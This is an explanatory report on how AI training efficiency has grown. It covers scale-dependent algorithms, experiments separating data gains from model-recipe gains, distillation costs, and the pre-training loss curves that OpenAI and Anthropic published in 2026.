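Scale-dependence matters most for predicting what algorithms could achieve without larger training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* compares two results from the first version of the experiments, a 21,400-fold gain at the growing frontier and a 155-fold gain for training runs fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The factor of 138 between them depends on the growth in compute, and most of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to the transformer.

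The yearly rate of gain at fixed compute depends on the period chosen. Forethought gives a doubling time of about 13 months, which fits a period beginning in 2017. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, by a member of the MIT team, spreads the same 155-fold gain over 2012–2023 and gets growth of 1.58 times a year, or a doubling time of about 18 months.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme compute limit. Let T be training compute and A the level of the algorithms. Better algorithms raise capability in proportion, but only while T is greater than A, so with T fixed, they can never raise capability above T². The experiments don't show a ceiling like this, but the model illustrates why it could be wrong to multiply compute by an independent algorithm factor.

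Limited compute can also stop researchers from finding improvements. A method whose advantage grows with scale may look unremarkable in a small test, and Gundlach and colleagues note that some could do worse at first. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations have the opposite problem and look good in small runs but not in large ones.

Even so, progress at fixed compute need not be slow. Forethought points out that today's larger training runs may have made useful some methods that nobody could have identified earlier. If so, past gains at 10¹⁸ FLOP are a poor guide to what researchers could find with compute fixed at a much higher level.

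### New evidence, and gains the experiments left out

Independent experiments support the idea that changing the architecture can alter the slope. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) tested transformers that become deeper during training. The model makes fewer passes through its middle layers early on, when it is learning simpler patterns, so it uses less compute at that stage. The researchers fitted a separate training recipe for each design to avoid mistaking poor tuning for a difference in scaling.

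The best version's compute multiplier over a standard transformer was 1.55 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 1.8 at 1.2 × 10²¹, and is projected to reach 2.7 at 10²⁵. This advantage grows much less with scale than the one the MIT team found for transformers over LSTMs, but the evidence comes from far larger runs. Chen and colleagues also tested their extrapolation by training a 7.4-billion-parameter model with eight times the largest compute used in the fit, and its loss matched the prediction. The experiments support the general idea that gains depend on scale, but they don't confirm the 352-fold figure because they don't include LSTMs.

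Mixtures of experts are probably another scale-dependent improvement. The MIT team assigned them a constant 2-fold gain, taken from the literature. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. A comment on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites another study that implies a 3-fold gain when one expert in eight is active and a 6-fold gain when one in 32 is.

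The commenter explains that a mixture of experts needs more tokens per active parameter than a dense model, so comparing the two on the same number of tokens underestimates the mixture's advantage. If the 7-fold figure is right, the total for 2023 rises from 3,360-fold to almost 12,000-fold, which is within a factor of two of the figure the team set out to explain.

The distinction also applies to recent models. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* finds that DeepSeek-V3's most important innovations work best at scale. This is another reason not to assume that a small developer could expect a gain as large as the elevenfold gap between DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.

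Other omitted methods would add to the total, though their gains may not depend on scale. Critics pointed to dozens of methods the team hadn't tested, including newer forms of attention and the Muon optimizer. One of the MIT researchers replied that these fell outside the period 2012–2023. That answers the criticism of the historical estimate, but it means the experiments can't show how fast methods have improved since 2023.

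The GPT-2 speedrun provides a rough check on that. Methods from the contest and the period before it imply growth of 1.61 times a year since 2019, very close to the experiments' 1.58 at 10¹⁸ FLOP. But for 2019–2023, which both cover, the experiments predict a 2.85-fold gain, while the speedrun trend implies a 6.77-fold gain. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* attributes part of the gap to speedrun methods that wouldn't work for larger models, and suggests that the experiments may also have missed some innovations.

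The experiments did not vary the training data or include post-training. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain with scale-dependent algorithms. Better data seems a more likely cause. According to the review, the dependence on scale may also change at larger scales, so a trend measured in tiny models may not continue.

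### Which improvements count as efficiency

Byrnes used the MIT results to sort improvements in language models into five categories. The last column of the table shows where each category falls among the six factors.

| Category | Examples | Place among the six factors |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithms | Architecture, optimizer | Algorithmic efficiency |
| Longer passages | Attention that needs less memory | Hardware efficiency, in part |
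| Optimizations for a particular setup | Number formats, division of work among chips | Hardware efficiency, or the use of more and faster chips |
| Data | Expert-written text, filtering, distillation | Data quality |
| Changes that aren't really efficiency | Human feedback, reasoning training, images, tools | None |

He guesses that learning algorithms, apart from the transformer, have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018. He allows about 3-fold for mixtures of experts, less than 1.5-fold for the small changes the MIT team measured and another 2-fold for methods they didn't test, which multiply to about 9-fold. He leaves out Chinchilla's balance between model size and training data because he counts it as part of using the transformer properly. The low figure for mixtures of experts is the weakest part of the estimate.

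Progress on longer passages is harder to measure. The original transformer could in principle handle a passage of any length, but beyond a certain point it needed so much memory that the chips did almost no useful work. A method from 2019 used less memory but made the model worse, and later versions recovered most of the lost quality. These changes made new uses possible, but a test on short passages would hardly show them.

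Double counting is most likely in the category of optimizations. Byrnes imagines a company that trains at 60% utilization, drops to 40% after buying more chips, and then returns to 60% with better software. Its engineers might reasonably claim a 1.5-fold improvement. But the six factors already include that benefit as growth in cluster size, so neither grouping should add another factor of 1.5.

Byrnes suspects that something like this lies behind a 2025 estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Seven years at that rate would give a 16,000-fold gain, which Byrnes cannot reconcile with the known changes to the transformer. Readers replied that Amodei was describing the current rate, not the average since 2018. Amodei also explicitly included running models more efficiently on their hardware, so his figure may be closer to a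 fall in the hardware required than in the compute required. Byrnes, who has never trained a language model, says he is still confused about what Amodei meant.

The boundaries of the last category are also disputable. One reader argued that human feedback and reasoning training do count as efficiency, since they let a small model match a larger one that lacks them on a benchmark. This is true for tests the larger model could pass with enough compute, but not for abilities that extra compute can't supply, such as interpreting images.

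The same reader pointed out that practice problems for reasoning training and the method for training on them are useless without each other. Dividing their joint gain between data quality and algorithmic efficiency raises the same difficulty as the 780-fold example, because the factor counted last is credited with the gain from combining them.

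## Training old and new model recipes on old and new data

Between 2019 and 2025, better public training data made small language models about 12 times as efficient, while better public model recipes (architecture, optimizer and training settings) made them 3.7 times as efficient. Patel and Han (2026) got these figures in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* by training each year's recipe on each year's dataset. The MIT experiments had varied only the recipe, so they couldn't measure the contribution of better data.

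### Millidge's case for data

The AI researcher Beren Millidge had proposed an experiment of this kind a year earlier, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Forecasters often call every gain that compute doesn't explain "algorithmic progress". Millidge thought most of these gains came from data.

His main example was Qwen3, a Chinese model family from 2025. Its architecture and training setup are practically the same as those of Llama 2, but it performs far better. He attributed nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's larger dataset, and especially to its data being closer to the tasks that people test models on. Qwen3 was trained on a lot of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions, while Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages. He compared this to the Flynn effect, the long rise in human IQ scores. He also noted that Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell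 training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from AI developers as far as he could tell.

Millidge admitted that he was relying on experience and had no detailed evidence. The Qwen3 example also mixes the amount of data with its quality, and the six-factor scheme counts the amount as compute. Another difficulty, raised by Epoch AI, is that some statistical studies still found very fast progress after trying to exclude distilled models and synthetic data.

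Millidge's example does show that data quality depends on what the data is used for. He suspected that Llama 2 knows more than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that.

### Forty-nine combinations

Patel and Han took one open recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2, and differ in optimizer, position encoding, activation function and much else. The datasets run from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb draws on scrapes of the whole web, and its makers trained a classifier to predict which text would improve a model.

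Seven recipes and seven datasets give 49 pairs. Training budgets ranged from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. For each pair, Patel and Han chose the model size that made the best use of the budget and tuned the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step. At 20 tokens per parameter, these budgets would be enough to train models of roughly 29 million to 290 million parameters.

Patel and Han measured performance with OLMES, which combines ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. They couldn't use loss, because a model has an advantage on text that resembles its own training data. OLMES scores are noisier than loss, so they repeated some runs with different random seeds.

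To get a compute multiplier, one plots score against compute for two combinations and reads off the horizontal distance between the curves.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Model recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Product of the two | 44 | 1.88 |
| Both changed together | 15 | 1.57 |

Patel and Han give the joint gain as a yearly rate of 1.57, which comes to 15-fold over six years.

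That is much slower than most statistical estimates, which range from about 2.5 to 10 times a year. The experiment leaves out post-training and any methods that companies kept secret. It also leaves out Chinchilla's balance of model size and data, because even the GPT-2 recipe used the best model size for its budget. Vladimir Nesov had asked for this kind of comparison when he objected to the GPT-3 retraining estimate.

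The gain from recipes still looks low. Methods from the GPT-2 speedrun and the years before it imply growth of 1.61 times a year with the data held fixed, compared with 1.24 here. One likely reason is that speedrun contestants tune everything for one small model, while developers of open recipes design them for much larger runs. The 3.7-fold gain therefore describes typical published recipes better than the best small-scale methods known in 2025.

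### Why the separate gains multiply to more than the joint gain

Multiplying the separate gains gives 44, about three times the joint gain of 15. One possible cause is that a better recipe helps less once the data has improved, just as the gains in the MIT ablations overlapped.

Converting scores to compute can produce the same shortfall even if the gains from better data and a better recipe don't overlap. Suppose the old combination gains 2 points from the first tenfold increase in compute and 6 points from the next. Better data worth 2 points is then equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute, and so is a better recipe worth 2 points. Together they add 4 points. The old combination would gain 4 points from the first tenfold increase and a third of the next, on a logarithmic scale, which is about 22 times the compute rather than 100. If the curve of scores against compute flattened instead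 of steepening, the effect would be the opposite. A steepening curve is plausible here because small models start near the level of guessing on multiple-choice questions.

Noise may also play a part, since the joint gain depends heavily on the results for the oldest and newest combinations.

Because of this shortfall, the split of the joint gain between data and recipe depends on which is changed first. Starting from the 2019 combination, changing the data first brings a 12-fold gain and leaves only 1.25-fold for the recipe. Changing the recipe first brings 3.7-fold and leaves about 4-fold for the data. On a logarithmic scale, data therefore accounts for 92% of the joint gain if it is changed first and 52% if it is changed second, an average of 72%.

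### What "88% additive" says about two separate factors

Patel and Han conclude that data and model improvements are mostly independent. They fitted the scores at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP as the sum of a recipe effect and a dataset effect, and this explained 88% of the variance. Because the fit has a separate term for every recipe and dataset, and their grid has only one run for each pair, it would explain about a quarter of the variance even in random scores. Correcting for this lowers the 88% to 84%, which is still high.

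It is good evidence that new recipes don't depend on one particular dataset to work. But the six-factor scheme requires more, because in E = C · a · d, better data has to multiply effective compute by the same factor whatever the recipe and budget. Additive scores imply this only if the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, at the same slope for every pair. The gap between 44 and 15 suggests that this doesn't hold very well, or that the remaining 12% matters a lot for the oldest and newest pairs. A high percentage can also hide interactions when one factor varies much more than the other, because that factor explains most of the variance by itself.

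The tuning also makes the effects of model recipe and data look more separate than they would to a developer that kept its old settings. Patel and Han chose a new model size and learning rate for each pair, so the scores already include any benefit from adapting the recipe to the data. This benefit can be large. In *Pre-training Under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues found that when models repeat a limited dataset many times, the best weight decay is 30 times the usual value. Weight decay is a setting that pulls parameters towards zero and discourages memorizing. Better settings for repeated data could count as better algorithms or as better use of data.

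So estimating *a* and *d* separately is reasonable for a rough account of past progress, but it is riskier to multiply a data gain measured with one recipe at one scale by a recipe gain measured in a different setting.

### Small models and easy questions

The largest budget in the experiment was 10¹⁹ FLOP. GPT-3 used about 31,000 times as much, and Grok 4 about 50 million times as much. The experiment's models were too small to do much on hard benchmarks, so the test questions had to be easy. The result therefore concerns basic knowledge and common sense, and could be quite different for long programming tasks.

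The datasets also don't improve steadily over time. Patel and Han report the Pile as one of the anomalies. It contains scientific papers, court opinions and program code as well as web pages, so ten question-answering benchmarks may be a poor measure of what a model learns from it.

Patel and Han also didn't test synthetic text or text that developers pay experts to write, which are the kinds of data Millidge had in mind. Their experiment supports his argument that data is important, but the improvements it measured were mostly broader scraping of the web and better selection of pages.

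### Making larger runs possible

Patel and Han think model research mattered mainly because it made much larger training runs possible, which a test of small models hardly measures. They cite Millidge's *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026), which describes how particular inventions removed obstacles to larger models.

The residual stream is the clearest case. In a plain stack of layers, each layer transforms the output of the one before, so their effects multiply. A signal that grows by 10% at every layer is almost 14,000 times larger after 100 layers, and one that shrinks by 10% at every layer almost disappears. A residual stream instead adds each layer's output to a running total, which slows this growth or decay enough to make deep networks trainable.

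QK norm is a smaller change with a similar purpose. Attention multiplies vectors to compare tokens, then takes exponentials of the results. These products tend to grow in larger models, and the exponentials can exceed what a low-precision number can hold, which makes training unstable. QK norm rescales the vectors before they are multiplied. Millidge reports that it has little effect on loss at small scales but is vital for stable training at large ones. A small experiment would therefore give it a multiplier close to 1.

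Mixtures of experts also remove a limit on the number of parameters. According to Millidge, the largest dense models have hundreds of billions, while the largest mixtures have around 10 trillion.

This account fits the MIT finding that some gains grow with scale, but the grid of small models can't test it. If the account is right, the six-factor scheme counts part of the value of model research as growth in cluster size, as it does with better systems software.

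### Whether data gains shrink in larger runs

Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for larger models, because they have capacity to spare for mediocre text. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) provide some evidence in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They trained models on random samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and on filtered versions of those samples. When the raw sample had 670 million tokens, models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better on it than on any of five filtered versions. A model with 15 million parameters did better on most of the filtered versions, and longer training seemed unlikely to change that.

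But raw text needs a lot of compute before it gives better results than filtered text. With a 1-billion-parameter model, raw text did better than text from one widely used filter after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, three passes through a sample of 2 billion tokens, and ten passes through one of 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues project that the full archive of 240 trillion tokens would do better than that filter's text at around 10³⁰ FLOP, which is 2,000 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. This projection extends to an archive 24,000 times as large as their biggest sample. They expect filtering to remain important where compute is the constraint, which includes every training run so far.

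Very strict filtering can already harm training because it leaves too little text. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) cites work in which about four passes through a dataset were as good as new text, but further passes helped less and less. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), the best 1% of a dataset gave a worse result than the next 9% because the model had repeated the smaller set too often. After 30 billion training tokens, the loss was 2.80 with the best 1% and 2.33 with the next 9%.

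Repetition could also make the data gain larger at scale. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run would use all of OpenWebText once at about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, just above the largest budget in Patel and Han's experiment. It would reach four passes at about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/800 of GPT-3's compute. The 2019 dataset is so small that it would severely handicap any large modern run. The 12-fold figure could therefore be too high or too low for larger models, depending on which effect is stronger.

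### The QualityPajama experiments

The broadest evidence on data and scale comes from Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*. They built QualityPajama, a set of 23 datasets made from Common Crawl text. Fourteen used different filters, and nine contained text that a language model had rewritten. They then trained more than 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters and fitted a scaling law for each dataset.

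Ardalani and colleagues found that changing the data altered both the exponents and the coefficients of the curves of loss against compute. The slopes therefore differed and the curves often crossed, so the best dataset at a small compute budget could be worse than another at a larger one. If data quality were a plain multiplier on compute, a better dataset would shift the curve sideways without changing its slope. The best ratio of tokens to parameters also differed between datasets, by a factor of up to 182 at the compute of Llama 3's largest model. A developer that changes its data but keeps the old balance of model size and tokens may miss much of the gain.

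Removing exact duplicates was especially effective. It left 83% of the text but, by the team's estimate, made training 100 times as efficient. The fitted constants imply that this gain grows with scale, from roughly 20-fold at 10²⁴ FLOP to more than 100-fold at 10²⁷.

These large multipliers need caution, because even an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens uses only about 10²² FLOP. The published gains are also inconsistent. Training on data with both exact and near-copies removed reportedly needs a tenth of the compute of training on data with only exact copies removed. That would make the total gain 1,000-fold, but the paper gives 300-fold. The crossing curves are more convincing than any single multiplier.

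*DataDecide* (2025) is more encouraging about small experiments. It trained models on 25 datasets and found that the ranking at 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better dataset at 1 billion in about 80% of comparisons. According to Ai2, these rankings used the ten multiple-choice tasks in OLMES, the same set that Patel and Han used. But going from 150 million to 1 billion parameters is only a 44-fold increase in compute if tokens grow in step with parameters. Small tests seem useful for choosing the next dataset to try, but much less reliable for estimating its value at the frontier.

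### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation can reduce training compute far more than filtering does, but only if somebody has already trained a suitable teacher model. The student model learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to all possible next tokens, which carry more information than the one token that came next.

The full cost has three parts. Let a student have N_S parameters and train on D_S tokens, and let its teacher have N_T parameters and have trained on D_T tokens. Then

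total compute ≈ 6 · N_S · D_S + 2 · N_T · D_S + 6 · N_T · D_T.

The total compute includes the student's training, the teacher's predictions on the student's text, and the teacher's own training. For example, suppose a student with 3 billion parameters is trained on 100 billion tokens, and its teacher has 30 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens. The student's training takes 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, the teacher's predictions 6 × 10²¹, and the teacher's training 1.08 × 10²³. An estimate that counts only the student's training includes less than 2% of the total.

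*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) compared distillation with ordinary training, using models with up to 12.6 billion parameters. Distillation worked better when a teacher model already existed or would have other uses, but only up to a compute budget that rose with the student's size. When the total compute included training a teacher for just one student, ordinary training always gave a lower loss for the same total.

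This is why distillation reduces requirements much more for followers than for the developer of the strongest model. A follower can learn from another company's model and count only what it takes to run that model, not to train it. The developer at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from. It would have to train one first, and that teacher would then be the strongest model. In the six-factor scheme, *d* can be very large for a target below the teacher's level and close to 1 for a target above it.

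The limit isn't absolute. Busbridge and colleagues found that students sometimes outperformed their teachers, and that too strong a teacher could make a student worse. A leading developer can also use its own models without needing a stronger one. Steven Byrnes mentions in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that a model can learn from answers produced with more thinking time, so that it later needs less thinking to give them. A leading developer may also distil its largest model into a cheaper one. Epoch AI thinks there is some chance that OpenAI's o3 learned partly from GPT-4.5.

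A model can make synthetic text by rewriting existing pages more clearly, so the text doesn't have to come from a stronger model. In the QualityPajama experiments, mixing rewritten and natural text worked better than using either alone, though the best mixture changed with scale. Patel and Han consider it crucial to find out how far such text can extend the supply of good data. If it can't add much, the largest source of gains in their experiment will slow down, because there is a limit to how much developers can improve their selection from a fixed stock of web pages. They have no particular reason to expect this slowdown, and they add that automated researchers could speed up progress on data, since a new dataset is easy to test by training a model on it.

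## The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026

OpenAI published the pre-training loss of 13 of its models on 22 November 2026, and Anthropic responded with its own curve on 4 December. Both companies had previously kept these figures private. OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did before, which suggests a jump in effective compute. The figures don't establish how large the jump was or whether it came from compute, algorithms or data, and they don't cover post-training.

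### What the companies released

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that modern AI rests mostly on training a very good predictor of text, and that the loss measures how good the predictor is. OpenAI measured every model on the same held-out code from its own codebase. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the main figures and the abilities Pachocki connects with each.

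| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Abilities that came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models | below 0.8 | below 2.2 | Large advances in computer security and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Solutions to open mathematical problems |

These losses are far below Chinchilla's 1.97, mainly because code is more predictable than ordinary web text. The floor of 1.82 in the refitted Chinchilla law therefore doesn't apply to them.

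METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, fitted two joined straight lines to OpenAI's data, excluding the company's unreleased internal model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Thirteen models are few for fitting a line with a bend, and the steeper part covers only about nine months. In the flatter period, loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, as *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out.

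Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling laws paper, gave the company's reply in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, only the slopes of the two curves are comparable because each company tests on its own code.

### From loss to effective compute

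In principle, a scaling law turns a loss into an amount of effective compute. Suppose that well-balanced runs with a fixed baseline method follow

L = L₀ + k / E^b,

where L₀ is the floor, E is effective compute, and k and b are constants. A second model with a lower loss then has more effective compute than the first by a factor of

E₂ / E₁ = ((L₁ − L₀) / (L₂ − L₀))^(1/b).

The constant k cancels, so the calculation needs only the floor and the exponent. The result covers everything that lowered the loss, including more chips, better use of them, better algorithms and better data.

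OpenAI has published neither constant for this series, so the next table is illustrative. It uses an assumed exponent of 0.1, close to the 0.093 that the MIT team measured for small transformers, and several possible values for the floor. The last column uses 0.69, the middle of the 0.68 to 0.70 range that Pachocki expects to bring further transformative capabilities.

| Assumed floor | Effective compute, loss from 0.91 to 0.76 | Effective compute, loss from 0.76 to 0.69 |
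|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 times | 2.6 times |
| 0.3 | 17 times | 5 times |
| 0.5 | 95 times | 23 times |
| 0.6 | 745 times | 315 times |

With a floor of 0.5, the part of the loss that training can still remove falls from 0.41 to 0.26, a ratio of 1.58, and 1.58 to the tenth power is about 95. With a floor of 0.3, it falls from 0.61 to 0.46, and the same calculation gives 17. The exponent, 0.1 here, matters about as much as the floor. The refitted Chinchilla law implies an exponent of 0.178 for balanced runs, which would reduce the 95 to 13 and the 17 to 5.

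OpenAI has fitted a law of this kind before. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a curve with a floor that predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code from smaller models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute. The report gives the curve's form but not its fitted constants. Even OpenAI may not know the floor well, since Pachocki lists it among the unknowns. The floor is extrapolated, and curves with quite different floors can pass close to the same points.

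Knowing the true ratio of effective compute between two of the models would help, but less than one might hope. If GPT-4 had five times GPT-3.5's effective compute, an exponent of 0.1 would put the floor at 0.45, and the later fall to 0.76 would take a 53-fold increase in effective compute. With ten times, the floor would be 0.60 and the later increase about 770-fold. Doubling the assumed ratio multiplies the estimated increase by about 15. Several ratios, with losses to three decimal places, would be a far better basis for the estimate than one.

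Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would show directly whether newer models get a lower loss from the same compute. Separating hardware from hardware efficiency would also require OpenAI to publish its chip-hours.

### Whether the losses are comparable

Loss per token depends on the tokenizer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 use the same one, but GPT-4o introduced another with a larger vocabulary. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that it isn't clear whether OpenAI corrected for the change. If the new tokenizer needs 5% fewer tokens for the same code (an assumed figure), each token carries more information and is harder to predict. A loss of 0.904 per new token would then equal 0.859 per old token, which would make GPT-4o a clear improvement on GPT-4 rather than almost level with it. METR's sevenfold acceleration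 would drop to roughly fourfold.

A change in the other direction could produce a false acceleration. If a 2026 tokenizer split code into 10% more tokens, a loss of 0.88 per token would become 0.80 even if the model predicted the code no better. OpenAI could remove the doubt by publishing the loss per character.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that it is, but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. Chance affects the comparison less than this might suggest, because every model is tested on the same code, so an unusually hard passage raises the loss of old and new models alike. A small set is more of a problem if it is unrepresentative, for example because newer training data happens to resemble it.

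Training data could distort the series even with a large test set. Patel and Han avoided loss in their experiment because of this problem. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as one of the unglamorous things developers adjust. A developer that doubles that share will lower its loss on code and may raise it on novels. In the six-factor scheme, this counts as a gain in data quality, *d*, but part of the gain is limited to one subject.

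Anyone can measure the loss of open models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov related base-model loss to general capability, and it made little difference whether he measured the loss on code, web text or miscellaneous training data. So code is probably a reasonable choice of test, though this result can't show what was in OpenAI's training mix.

Vladimir Nesov thinks both companies keep training their existing base models on more text between releases. If he is right, some of the published points come from models trained on far more tokens than is optimal for their size, and others perhaps from models trained on too few. The formula above assumes that each run balances model size and tokens, so for an overtrained model it gives the compute that a balanced run would have needed to reach the same loss, which is less than the developer actually used.

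### Explanations for the sudden fall

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI was late to scale up pre-training. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to do so for two years. A model code-named Spud followed around March 2026, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research arriving at once. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 Astra came another five or six months after Spud. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, so OpenAI had time for one or more bigger runs on hardware it already had. gw argues that any other explanation has to improve on this one, and faults METR for leaving it out.

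Some arithmetic supports gw. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year. Under the illustrative law, that growth alone should lower a loss of 0.90 by about 0.06 in a year if the floor is 0.5, or 0.09 if it is 0.3. OpenAI's loss fell by only 0.022 a year before 2026. On these assumptions, it is the slow years that are unusual, and the faster fall that followed looks at least partly like catching up. A correction for the tokenizer could explain some of the difference between the expected and actual fall, but probably not all of it.

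The rush doesn't seem to require a new kind of progress either. At 0.156 a year, the loss falls by about 0.12 in nine months, roughly from 0.88 to 0.76. Under the illustrative law, that takes a 45-fold increase in effective compute if the floor is 0.5, or a tenfold increase if it is 0.3. New construction would supply only a small part of this in nine months. But OpenAI's final runs took less than a tenth of its research compute spending in 2024, so it had room to enlarge a run about tenfold by moving chips from other work. If it also had two years of unused improvements that together tripled effective compute, the total increase would be thirtyfold.

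The two parts may not be separable because many improvements are scale-dependent, as Davidson notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). A developer that adopts such methods and scales up late gets the larger multiplier at the same time as the extra compute. As with the MIT experiments, the share of the gain attributed to each depends on which is calculated first.

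Others think the loss is falling faster because AI coding agents have sped up AI research. If that is the main cause, the loss should keep falling at the new rate or faster. If OpenAI was mostly using up a backlog, the fall should slow once the backlog is gone. Nine months of data are consistent with both explanations.

### Anthropic's 10²⁶ FLOP

Anthropic released one compute figure with its loss curve. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reported it as an upper limit of 10²⁶ FLOP for most of Anthropic's frontier models, with many using considerably less. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed that the figure includes post-training.

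The claim is narrower than backslashN's wording suggests. In a reply, Nesov points out that it covers most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities, but not all of them, and no unreleased models. The largest, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more, and Nesov thinks Opus 5.5 probably did too.

10²⁶ FLOP is still remarkably low. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about five times as much in 2025. At 40% utilization, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, or less than three days on all of Colossus 2. So some of the 2026 models advanced the frontier more because of algorithms, data and post-training than because of an exceptional amount of compute. The figure is not direct evidence about OpenAI, whose acceleration METR measured.

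Nesov's revision of his estimates shows how far off outsiders can be. With N active parameters and r training tokens per active parameter, the 6ND rule becomes C ≈ 6rN². He first assumed that the Opus 4 models had 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter, which gives 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After Anthropic's statement, he guessed 450 billion and 60, which gives 7.3 × 10²⁵. Halving the tokens per parameter and cutting the parameters by about a third lowered his compute estimate by a factor of about four.

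Nesov also guesses that methods available since early 2026 give about three times as much effective compute per FLOP. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, an equally good model would then need only 10²⁶ FLOP. Such methods may also help explain why smaller Claude models did so well, though Nesov suspects that one of them, Opus 4.8, may have learned partly from a Mythos base model. The compute used to train that base model would not normally be counted in Opus 4.8's total.

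### Capability that the loss misses

Teaching a model to reason doesn't change its pre-training loss, because that training happens after pre-training. oaoage reproduces examples from Kaplan's article, with scores on Anthropic's own index of general capability.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
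| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, but their scores differed by 15.5 points. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI did not train to reason at length, had a much better base model but scored below both reasoning models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028 and the index rose by 10 points. At that rate, o1's gain of 15.5 points corresponds very roughly to a fall in loss of 0.043, or two years of progress at OpenAI's pace before 2026. This estimate rests on a single pair of models whose post-training also differed, so it indicates little more than the size of the effect.

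The trends in capability and loss also changed speed at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score on Epoch's capability index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around when reasoning models arrived. OpenAI's loss was barely changing then. It began to fall quickly in 2026, but the capability indices showed no matching change in trend.

METR proposed an explanation in a note on 5 December. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarizes it as a hypothesis that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the text a model writes while working out an answer. This skill affects capability scores but not pre-training loss. If it improved quickly while the loss was flat, and more slowly once the loss began to fall, total capability could rise quite smoothly.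 METR reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

The industry trend may also combine two separate changes. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist separates the companies and finds that OpenAI's capability growth roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. He suggests that both accelerations came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later. If so, coding agents would not be needed to explain the second acceleration. His account relies on sparse and noisy scores, and because it concerns capability, it doesn't explain OpenAI's falling loss.

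### Post-training in the arithmetic

Ivanov's measurements are the clearest reason to treat post-training separately. Among open reasoning models with the same base-model loss, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). If that is typical, about half of recent progress came from parts of training that loss can't track. He isn't sure the result applies to closed models.

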